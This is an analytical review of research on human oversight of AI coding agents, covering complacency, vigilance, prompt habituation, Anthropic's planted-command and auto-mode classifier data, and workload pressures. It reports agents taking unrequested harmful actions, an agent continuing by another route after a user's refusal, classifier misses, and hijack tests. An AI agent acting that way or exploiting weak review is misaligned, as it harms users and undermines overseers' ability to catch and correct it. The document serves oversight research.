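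The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (p-value 0.52). The only other sign of a difference is a borderline result (p-value 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis) on a ten-point scale that also counts how confident recruiters were. The HBS AI Institute's retrospective on the experiment, *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, calls the results "clear and striking", which is fair for the time people spent but not for their accuracy.

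The economist Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson, that recruiters relied on the better AI too little. It would have scored 85% alone, and they brought that down to 74% by overruling it. He is right about this task, because recruiters who got 72% right unaided had little prospect of improving on an AI that got 85% unless they could tell which of its recommendations were wrong. Dell'Acqua's theory assumes that effort guarantees a correct decision, but in the experiment it fell far short of doing so.

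Collins also notes that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. One group read that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other read that its AI had performed "well" and made "some". The wording alone might have changed how hard people worked. He expects the effect on time to replicate, but not the effect on accuracy.

### What later experiments found

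Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, confirm that people make less effort when an AI seems sure, but find that this does little harm. They asked 1,501 people to each judge whether 30 statements were true, and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when its estimate was 50%. Wherever the AI was confident, people were less accurate than it was because they gave too much weight to their own opinions. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people judged 62% of the statements correctly.

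That pattern suggests checking only the uncertain cases, which a second experiment tested. When people judged every statement with the AI's help, they were right 72.3% of the time. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people judged only the rest, accuracy rose to 74.9% and the human time per statement fell by more than half. The AI alone would have been right about 73.3% of the time. This is good experimental evidence that less human checking can produce better results.

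The policy worked because the AI's stated probabilities were accurate. Of the statements it rated 90% likely to be true, about 90% were. The researchers had made the probabilities accurate by adjusting the AI's raw scores, using tens of thousands of statements with known answers. Few companies have comparable data for an agent's work. The study also counted every mistake equally, so it can't show when a possible error is serious enough to justify a check even though the AI is confident.

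As AI improves, human checking on this task becomes almost unnecessary. In their August 2026 update, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that people would still do better than GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, on 13.9% of statements. But the advantage would be so small that sending those statements to people would barely raise overall accuracy. This is a prediction from the earlier results, and nobody has tested it with new participants.

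Sending uncertain cases to people also helps less if they copy the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues found that people who checked research papers with AI assistance detected fewer major errors.

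In all of these experiments, people judged single answers, predictions or papers over a short period. None followed reviewers through months of an agent's work, so they show how people respond to an AI's apparent quality, but not whether a long run of success leads them to check too little.

### How to tell calibration from complacency

Automation complacency means checking a system less because it has usually worked. People whose trust is well calibrated may also check less for that reason, so a fall in checking, like a rise in approvals, could reflect either one. Trust is calibrated if people check less where the evidence supports it and check more when the evidence changes.

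One way to distinguish sensible delegation from excessive trust is to give people an AI that is usually wrong on the questions they have to answer. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment that did this. People without AI answered 27% of questions correctly, and those with it only 9%. Paying people for accuracy raised the score with AI to 16%. These people clearly trusted the model too much, but that may not have been carelessness. Someone whose previous AI tools were usually right could have had good reasons to follow this one.

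Another warning sign is that people trust a system before it has a record to support that trust. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people spent about 15 minutes trying an AI system for reviewing research literature. Afterwards, 35% rated their trust in its summaries without further human checking at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who expected to save more time tended to trust the summaries more (correlation 0.30). It can be reasonable to skip a check that takes a lot of effort, but that effort isn't evidence that the output is right. The study recorded opinions and didn't measure whether anyone skipped a check.

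A company can test its reviewers more directly by having experts examine a random sample of the outputs the reviewers chose not to check. Suppose the experts find harmful errors in 4 of 400 outputs, or 1%. The reviewers were right to skip the checks if each error would have cost $500, but wrong if each would have cost $50,000, even though 99% of the outputs were fine.

The audit shows whether reviewers are checking too little, but not why. To find out why, the company has to change something reviewers can see. It could tell a randomly chosen half of them that the agent has just been updated, or that errors in one category now cost ten times as much. Calibrated reviewers should then check the affected outputs more, before anything goes wrong, and check the rest as much as they did before. If reviewers know about the change and keep approving at the same speed, that is good evidence of complacency,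 unless the change doesn't affect them personally. To rule that out, the company would have to make reviewers bear a share of the higher cost and see whether they start checking more.

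## Why do reviewers miss errors they are asked to look for?

Reviewers sometimes let errors through because checking isn't worth the effort, but they also miss errors they are trying to find. Psychologists have studied four mechanisms that could explain this. Attention fades during a long watch, people look less often at automation that has been working, they stop reading prompts they have seen many times, and they overlook things that rarely appear. Any of these could make a reviewer catch fewer of an agent's errors after months with few visible problems, so they are hard to tell apart outside a laboratory. Reviewers can also simply choose the wrong check. In a recent experiment with a coding agent, most people checked the code, but many of their checks could not have revealed the fault.

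### Losing attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips as the hours passed. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why.

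In Mackworth's laboratory version of the job, people watched a clock-like dial whose hand moved in regular steps and reported whenever it made a double step. According to Gizmodo, there were about 12 double steps per half-hour, in sessions that usually lasted two hours. If the hand moved once a second, that is roughly one double step in 150. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Klein and Feltmate (2025) note in *The vigilance decrement* that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

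Many later experiments have found the same decline, but psychologists still disagree about what gets worse. In signal detection theory, an observer can miss more targets because her sensitivity falls, so she is less able to tell targets from everything else, or because her criterion rises, so she needs more evidence before she reports one. She may also miss targets because she isn't looking. The invented figures below show a code reviewer whose detection rate falls from 84% to 69% in each of these ways.

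| What has changed | Faulty outputs caught | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 84% | 16% |
| She needs stronger evidence before she objects | 69% | 7% |
| She is worse at telling faulty work from sound | 69% | 16% |
| She isn't looking 18% of the time | 69% | 13% |

*Beyond detection rate* criticizes much of this research for recording only the detection rate, which isn't enough to tell the last three rows apart. Reviews in the 1970s mostly concluded that observers became stricter. A 1995 re-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found some loss of sensitivity in the vast majority. Klein and Feltmate think the question is still open, partly because observers in many of these studies gave so few false alarms. An observer who has stopped looking will also seem both stricter and less sensitive, although her judgement and eyesight haven't changed.

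It is uncertain how much of this applies to agents. Mackworth's double steps lasted only a moment, whereas a faulty line of code stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between vigilance experiments and reading medical scans. The complexity of the task also matters. In several experiments where people watched 6 to 36 sources, performance hardly declined over several hours, though they missed many signals throughout. Fading attention is therefore a plausible explanation for missed errors when someone watches an agent's log scroll past, but a weaker one when they review its finished work at their own pace.

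### Looking less at automation that has been working

An operator with several jobs can't watch everything at once. If automation handles one of them, she usually finds nothing wrong when she checks it, while the other jobs keep needing her attention. So she checks the automation less often, and is looking elsewhere when it fails. Unlike Mackworth's observers, she may be fully alert and working hard.

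*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency about automation harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunctions it missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

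After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was, so they could evidently see the failures and stay alert long enough to catch them. They missed failures because they were dividing their attention between tasks. They may still have divided it reasonably, since monitoring the automation more closely would have made their steering or fuel management worse.

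Later flight-simulator experiments used automation closer to real levels of reliability and found severe effects on monitoring, which got worse as operators gained experience. Mitchell and colleagues emphasise that an agent's user is pursuing her own goal while she supervises, which usually puts her in the position that caused trouble in 1993. A reviewer with no other task may be much less prone to complacency.

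### Approving familiar prompts without reading them

The first time a coding agent asks permission to run a command, the user reads the request. It turns out to be harmless, and so do the next thirty. Because the prompts look alike and the same click dismisses them all, she begins to respond to the appearance of the box instead of its words, and eventually clicks before reading anything.

This is habituation, which depends on how often the person has seen the prompt. It differs from complacency, which depends on how the agent has behaved, so someone who distrusts her agent can still click by reflex. A prompt with an unfamiliar layout should get her attention back even if her opinion of the agent stays the same.

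The idea that people habituate to agents' prompts comes mainly from research on computer security warnings, rather than from a single founding experiment. In that research, people paid less attention to a warning the more often they saw it. Wu and colleagues note that most of this research took place outside software development, and that separate research on permission prompts found that people often don't understand the request.

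A person who can't judge a request may approve it even after reading every word. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files and found uninformative approval prompts in 31 of them. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, the user had let the agent act without asking.

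People may also approve requests because refusing seems pointless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes an interviewee who turned down several requests, then watched the agent carry on by another route and couldn't tell whether it was still keeping within the limit. The study quotes no one who admits to approving requests blindly, but it warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and doesn't necessarily mean that trust is growing.

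*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for habituation in reviews of AI-written code. As the researchers expected, approval rose steadily, with no sudden jump. They also expected the language of the comments to deteriorate, but it didn't, which is some evidence against reviewers responding automatically. But a habituated reviewer might write nothing on most changes and a good comment on the few she reads, so the remaining comments would look as thoughtful as before.

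### Missing errors because they are rare

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images in a simulated airport baggage screening task. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed quadrupled, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports. Radiologists, airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards also miss more targets when targets are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

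A leading explanation is that people who almost never find a target start to need more evidence before they call something a target, and give up searching sooner. They may also get so used to pressing the "nothing here" button that they press it before they have finished searching. Clicking "approve" on an agent's work could become automatic in the same way.

The effect has replicated well. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people became much stricter about reporting a target when targets were rare, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not change reliably. The true effect may be smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons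 that qualified.

Caruso and colleagues also found larger shifts in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. Each time they correctly answer "nothing here", the feedback reminds them how rare targets are. Reviewers of an agent's work seldom get such immediate feedback, so these studies may overstate how much rarity affects them. Without feedback, people who sort items one at a time sometimes do the opposite and begin to count borderline cases as targets. Reviewers who rarely see a serious fault might start objecting to trivial ones.

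The effect of rare targets may also overlap with that of fading attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering caused most misses of the rare targets. If they are right, much of the rare-target effect comes from people not paying attention, which should slightly lower measured sensitivity. The average fall in the meta-analysis was small and could have been zero, so the two accounts are in some tension. Mackworth's test had rare targets too, so it could not show how much of each person's difficulty came from the length of the watch and how much from the rarity of the double steps.

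A better agent can make its reviewers worse at catching errors while still leaving fewer errors in the finished work. If the share of outputs that are faulty falls from 50% to 1%, and reviewers go from missing 10% of the faulty outputs to missing 40%, the share of all outputs that are faulty and missed falls from 5% to 0.4%.

### What happened when 1,053 testers saw a dangerous command

Anthropic's planted-command experiment is the largest test of whether people notice a bad request from an agent. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was recording. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless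 because only the text had changed.

The testers blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier, a model that decides whether an agent's action may go ahead, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals are enough to work out how often each combination of tester and classifier decisions occurred.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
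| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5.2% of those it missed, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, just six more than the classifier alone.

The testers had little at stake. A command that would wipe a project is much less alarming on a research vendor's machine than on a developer's own computer, and some testers may have noticed the command and reasonably assumed it could do no damage. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. The 13.6% figure is precise for these testers in this environment, but developers protecting their own work might block considerably more.

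Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. All four mechanisms would produce this drop, because by the fiftieth prompt a tester has been working longer, seen the agent do nothing wrong, clicked the same box many times and learned that dangerous commands are rare.

The fall could also occur without anybody's attention changing. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late averages come from different people. Suppose 80% of the testers who saw the command early were careful readers who would block 20% of such commands at any point, and the rest were fast clickers who would block 5%. The early average would be 17%. If only the fast clickers got through 50 prompts before their sessions ended, the late average would be 5%. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to swap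 in the command, or whether testers with long sessions differed from the rest. Placing the command at random, and comparing early and late placements only among testers who completed more than 50 prompts, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

It seems unlikely that the later commands were simply harder to recognise. If they had been, the classifier should have missed more of them too, but its block rate stayed flat.

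### How far the classifier comparison goes

Anthropic didn't publish how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in this experiment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier evaluation in which the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, so its success doesn't come from blocking indiscriminately.

In the same evaluation, however, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who said "clean up the PR" had not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

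People should have an advantage there, because a user knows what she meant. But the testers had little chance to use it, because each planted command was recognizable as dangerous from its text alone and they had no project of their own. Some of the 52 real actions were in the collection because an employee had refused them. Anthropic says the classifier is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

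Evidence from real sessions points the same way as the experiment but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the system flagged more harmless sessions in one group, that group would look safer than it was. Anthropic makes the classifier and was about to turn it on by default, so independent replication would be especially useful.

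People can do far better than 13.6% at an approval prompt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without software backgrounds approved or refused each of 18 actions in an agent's simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, and participants refused 59.6% of them. They took about eight seconds over each action. The prompts described each action in plain language, the study lasted around 11 minutes, and more than a third of the prompts deserved refusal. The participants were also judging something different, since an unrequested phone call to the airport, which 30 of the 34 allowed, is not a dangerous command.

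Showing participants fewer prompts, with a higher share of bad ones, did not improve their performance in another version of Yan's experiment. A model automatically approved eight harmless actions, so participants saw only ten prompts, seven of which were for actions that went too far. They refused 53.9% of those seven, slightly less than before. The session was too short for much boredom or habit to develop, so the result might be different in longer sessions.

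### Missing a defect while checking for it

*Looks Fine to Me* begins with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI. Several had kept prompting and approving while caring only whether the final result worked. One called this a failure of discipline, not awareness: "I know I am doing it." Others noticed only afterwards, including one who had stopped checking until the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

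In the experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a silent defect, one that passed the automatic checks supplied with the task. In the remaining two, it visibly failed those checks, and a comment explained the problem. Participants had to pass the checks before moving on, so they could hardly overlook a visible failure. The instructions warned them that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

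Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 9 of 12 on one task to 1 of 12 on another, where a wrong comparison sign made the program merge a class ending at ten o'clock with the next class in the same room. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants' confidence barely predicted their success. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

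A person can check a program carefully and still miss its error. In one task, the program had to add up a gym member's charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds as well. A participant could rerun the supplied example, ask the agent to check its work and try a cancelled $50 charge, and everything would look right. The defect appears only if she enters a $50 charge with a $50 refund, which should leave a balance of zero but leaves $50. To find it, she has to think of refunds as something that might go wrong.

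The researchers traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks.

| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two defects in other ways. The most common cause of failure was a check that was too general, such as asking the agent whether the code was correct. In five tasks, participants saw a result that revealed the defect but misread it. Laziness explains few of the failures, since participants relied on the compulsory check alone in only six tasks.

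Outward signs of effort were also misleading. Participants who fixed a defect went without typing for 62% of the task, compared with about 43% for those who missed it, and they took 10.8 minutes rather than 5.8. They probably spent some of the time without typing on reading and thinking, but fixing a defect also takes time, so they may have taken longer partly because they found it. In the eye-tracking data, people who fixed defects seemed to move their eyes less, but this pattern disappeared or reversed among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other. Heart and breathing measurements showed no reliable difference either.

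Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better sign of whether they had caught the defect than their confidence was. Those 16 people rated their thoroughness nearly a point higher, out of five, on the task where they caught the defect. They apparently had some sense of when they were checking harder than usual, even though they were sure of the result either way.

The four attention mechanisms explain little of this. Defects weren't rare, since four of every six programs started out faulty. Participants also didn't get worse over the session. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how well they had done on earlier tasks. They made extra checks equally often in both halves, but in the second half they aimed them better and understood the results more often. Programming skill also mattered. The seven advanced programmers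 fixed 57% and the six beginners fixed 17%, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. This resembles complacency after a single success, but the 11 tasks came from only six people, and performance before and after visible failures was nearly the same overall. The experiment also had no human-written code for comparison, so they might have missed as many defects in a colleague's work.

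### Which mechanism can each agent study identify?

An experiment can separate the four mechanisms by changing one condition at a time. If detection recovers after a rest, fading attention is the likely cause. If it recovers when the reviewer has no other work, complacency is more likely. Redesigning the prompt would test habituation, and raising the share of faulty outputs would test the effect of rarity. None of the studies of agents described here has run all of these tests, so their evidence for how reviewers behave is much stronger than their evidence for the cause.

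| Study | What it can identify | What it only suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted-command experiment by Anthropic | Testers with little at stake approved most clearly dangerous commands | Any of the four mechanisms, since each predicts less blocking after 50 prompts |
| Yan | People can refuse most of an agent's unrequested actions in a short session with clear prompts | That long sessions, repetition or rarity made Anthropic's testers do worse |
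| *Looks Fine to Me* | Many checks failed because they could not reveal the defect | Complacency returning after a single correct result |
| Yu and colleagues | Repeat reviewers on GitHub approved more and commented less | Habituation, without any measure of missed errors |
| *Beyond Lexical Metrics* | Reviewers' behaviour changed while the language of their comments held up | Habituation that affects how often people comment but not how well |

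## How do workload, incentives and company decisions reduce human checking?

A reviewer can be alert, skilled and suspicious of an agent and still check very little because she doesn't have time. Suppose five agents each send 12 requests an hour for review, and a proper check takes four minutes. Checking all 60 requests would take 240 minutes every hour, which would require four reviewers working without a break. If the company assigns only one, she has one minute for each request, and adding a sixth agent would cut that to 50 seconds.

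She could spend four minutes on each of 15 randomly chosen requests and approve the other 45 unread. If a four-minute check catches 80% of the errors in the requests she reads, she would catch 20% of all errors. Spending one minute on every request would catch more if a one-minute check finds over 20% of errors, which is plausible because obvious errors take the least time to find. Both options would probably catch far fewer than the 80% she could catch with four minutes for each request.

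She could instead spend four minutes on every request and make the agents wait. She would then review 15 requests an hour, or three per agent. An agent that can send 12 requests an hour without waiting works for five minutes between requests, so each agent would work for 15 minutes of every hour and wait for the other 45. Few companies that bought agents to save time will accept that for long.

Running five agents at once is rare outside AI companies, though 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI did it at some point in one week. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn of "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene". Reviewers can also be overloaded in short bursts that an hourly average hides. If 30 of the 60 requests arrive within ten minutes, the reviewer has 20 seconds for each.

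### Practitioners' reasons for skipping checks

Some people who work with agents say they skip checks for lack of time. *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey in which 107 people answered questions about permission requests. Of these 107, 42.1% said they sometimes reduce or skip review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload. While 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, 25.2% said their attention was limited or had declined.

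In the interviews, people described checking less under time pressure. One person with three hours to deliver something said, "I'm not going to read anything", and planned only to test the result before releasing it. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. A third said there were too many requests to go through them all.

The 42.1% figure is good evidence that workload matters, but the survey combined time, fatigue and overload in a single answer, so it doesn't separate people who were busy from people who were tired. People who skip the agent's reasoning can still check its work. In the wider sample of 115, 73.9% said they manually reviewed the agent's changes, and someone short of time may sensibly read the change itself instead of the agent's explanation.

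The 25.2% figure may be too low. On a different question, 33.6% of the same respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, so at least nine people reported growing less careful without describing their attention as limited or declining.

People also gave reasons other than workload. In the survey, 31.8% said they paid less attention after an agent had performed reliably several times. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so the same person may be both busier and more trusting. The survey relied on self-reports from volunteers, and it can't show how much of any decline comes from workload and how much from trust.

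### Output targets, authority and blame

Managers can reduce the time spent checking each piece of an agent's work by raising output targets, even if they never ask for less checking. Suppose a programmer must finish 12 changes in an eight-hour day, which gives her 40 minutes for each. She spends 30 minutes directing the agent and 10 checking its work. A better agent then needs only 15 minutes of direction, and her manager doubles the target to 24 changes. She now has 20 minutes for each change, which leaves five for checking. She still spends two hours a day checking, but on twice as many changes.

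A target like this also makes checking less worthwhile under the cost-benefit rule, since every minute she spends on a check puts her further behind. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies drop targets such as maximising output and reward good oversight instead. They also recommend that whoever approves an agent's work shouldn't benefit from the approval, which is hard to arrange when the overseer is the agent's user. Mitchell and colleagues base both proposals on earlier research and didn't test them on agents.

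Rewarding results instead of volume might encourage human checking. In October 2026 Amazon's engineering leaders revised their role guideline for software engineers to stress the outcome over the choice of tools (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). Such a rule encourages checking only if a fault that appears six months later still counts against the outcome.

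Some overseers notice errors but have no authority to stop the agent. Imagine a customer service worker who notices that an agent is quoting the wrong refund policy. She can report it, but only the engineering team can pause the agent, and they take three days to reply. If the agent has 200 such conversations a day, another 600 customers get the wrong answer in that time. She also has less reason to check carefully next time.

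A reviewer who has one minute per request may still be blamed for the errors she misses, which makes those errors worse for her but gives her no more time to check. Her name could be on up to 60 approvals an hour. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists accountability as a role for the human, separate from correcting errors. A company could therefore keep a person in the process to have someone answerable, even if she has little chance of catching anything. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports IBM's warning that putting humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering".

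### Claude Code changes its default

Sometimes a company removes the human check on purpose. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. In this mode a classifier, rather than the user, checks each action and blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. On 22 October, Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most Claude apps the following week.

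Anthropic's stated reasons for auto mode were safety and speed. For safety, it pointed to the 97% approval rate for permission prompts and to its planted-command experiment, in which the classifier far outperformed the testers. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that auto mode also lets agents work nine times longer between interruptions. Among business customers who adopted it, users of auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests. Those users may have been more productive already, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure faults. Anthropic also earns more when people use its models more, so it has a commercial reason to keep agents running.

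The change did not affect users who had already set a different default. Large business customers and people who use Claude through other cloud services still had to opt in during August, and administrators could turn auto mode off altogether. Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

Some customers also decide for themselves which actions a person should check. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built a filter that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. Such a filter would reduce the 60 requests an hour to six, and one reviewer could spend four minutes on each and still have 36 minutes free. Zhou now uses auto mode and usually runs three or four sessions at once, but he reads the agent's comments on colleagues'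 code himself before they go out. Chad Kunsman, at the software company Gusto, goes back to checking each action by hand when an agent touches production infrastructure. Vorwerck wrote these accounts for Anthropic, which had good reason to feature careful customers, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical.

Users who accepted the new default stopped seeing most approval prompts, whether or not their trust or attention had changed. A fall in manual approvals after 14 August is therefore very weak evidence of complacency. It also doesn't show earned trust, since many users made no decision about the change.

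### What the flagged sessions can show

Anthropic supported the change with data from real use in May and June 2026, before auto mode was the default. It took sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data, and had a model grade each one on two scales from 0 to 10. One scale measured how severe any harm was, with 7 meaning damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

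Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, and manual approval had the higher rate at every level of severity. But because these percentages cover only flagged sessions, they could differ this way even if both modes were equally safe, as the hypothetical figures below show.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
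| Flagged sessions | 190 | 500 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 12 | 12 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Harmful share of all sessions | 0.12% | 0.12% |

This could happen if the safety system also flags dangerous attempts that the classifier has already blocked. Those sessions would add to the auto mode total even though they caused no harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions each mode had, or what share of them the system flagged.

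Users also chose their own mode, so manual approval would look worse than it is if people kept it for risky work. Conversely, if auto mode sessions are longer, a per-session comparison would understate how safe auto mode is, because the agent has more opportunities to do damage in each session.

If the grading model, like the classifier, tends to assume that the user agreed to a dangerous action, it would record the harm as requested, and the 2.4% would exclude that session. Human graders who hadn't seen either model's judgment could check for this.

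The August switch allows a better comparison than the one Anthropic published, because users who had never set a default moved to auto mode on a date they didn't choose. Comparing serious harm per session for only those users in the weeks before and after the switch, including sessions that nobody flagged, would remove much of the self-selection.

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI models for safety, also tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. A second firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack agents running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only about one attempt in 1,100 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks at all, so Trajectory's result mostly reflects the models' own resistance rather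 than the classifier's effect.

### Are people pushed out, or were they never really in?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of current agents pushes people out of oversight, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, and its interface is organised around the agent's processing rather than what a person needs to judge it. Users are also trying to get their own work done, so they tire and start approving by habit. They also get less practice at the work itself, and so lose some of the judgement that oversight requires.

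Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline in scrutiny could reinforce itself. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success when it trains the next agent, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers would approve these more easily and scrutinise them even less. They present this as a possibility, and nobody has yet measured it in a deployed agent.

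They consider the objection that people will adapt, as people did when they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise one step of a plan that is already running. The tasks are different, but that doesn't settle whether people can get better at authorising steps, the harder task.

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, has much the same view of human attention but reaches a different conclusion. Lyons (2026), in *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, quotes him as saying that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions begin well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He was milder than the article's title, saying that Amazon's staff are "not huge fans" of the practice and that companies should use it "judiciously, where you absolutely need it".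 He therefore opposes frequent approval prompts but leaves room for a person to approve a few important actions.

Amazon's alternative is what Brandwine calls "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, so the logs record that an agent did something on behalf of a named person, and whoever deployed the agent is responsible for the result. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, called in November for stricter controls, limits on access and continuous monitoring of agents, according to Skai.gr's *AWS* (2026). Brandwine offered experience and examples from other fields but no measurements of Amazon's own reviewers. Amazon also sells services for running agents, and Hembree (2026) points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that frequent human checks would slow its customers down, but adds that this doesn't make the argument wrong.

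The best reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that nominal approval protected people very little. If testers stop about 14% of dangerous commands and a classifier stops 89%, replacing human approval with the classifier reduces human involvement and still makes users safer, at least against commands of that kind. But the approval system was badly designed, because it wore people out. Someone who sees six prompts an hour instead of 60 might read them, so the failure at 60 is as much a reason to improve the prompts as to remove them.

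The two sides are closer than they seem, since Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automating checks that don't need human judgement and setting limits that reserve people's attention for decisions that do. They still disagree about how people will use the attention freed by removing the prompts. If a user reads the finished work instead, she may oversee the agent better than before, but if she starts three more agents, she may soon be as overloaded as she was with the prompts.

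### Human review inside frontier AI companies

The companies that build the most advanced models have gone furthest in handing review to machines. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from Apollo Research, concludes from the companies' published figures that people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity.

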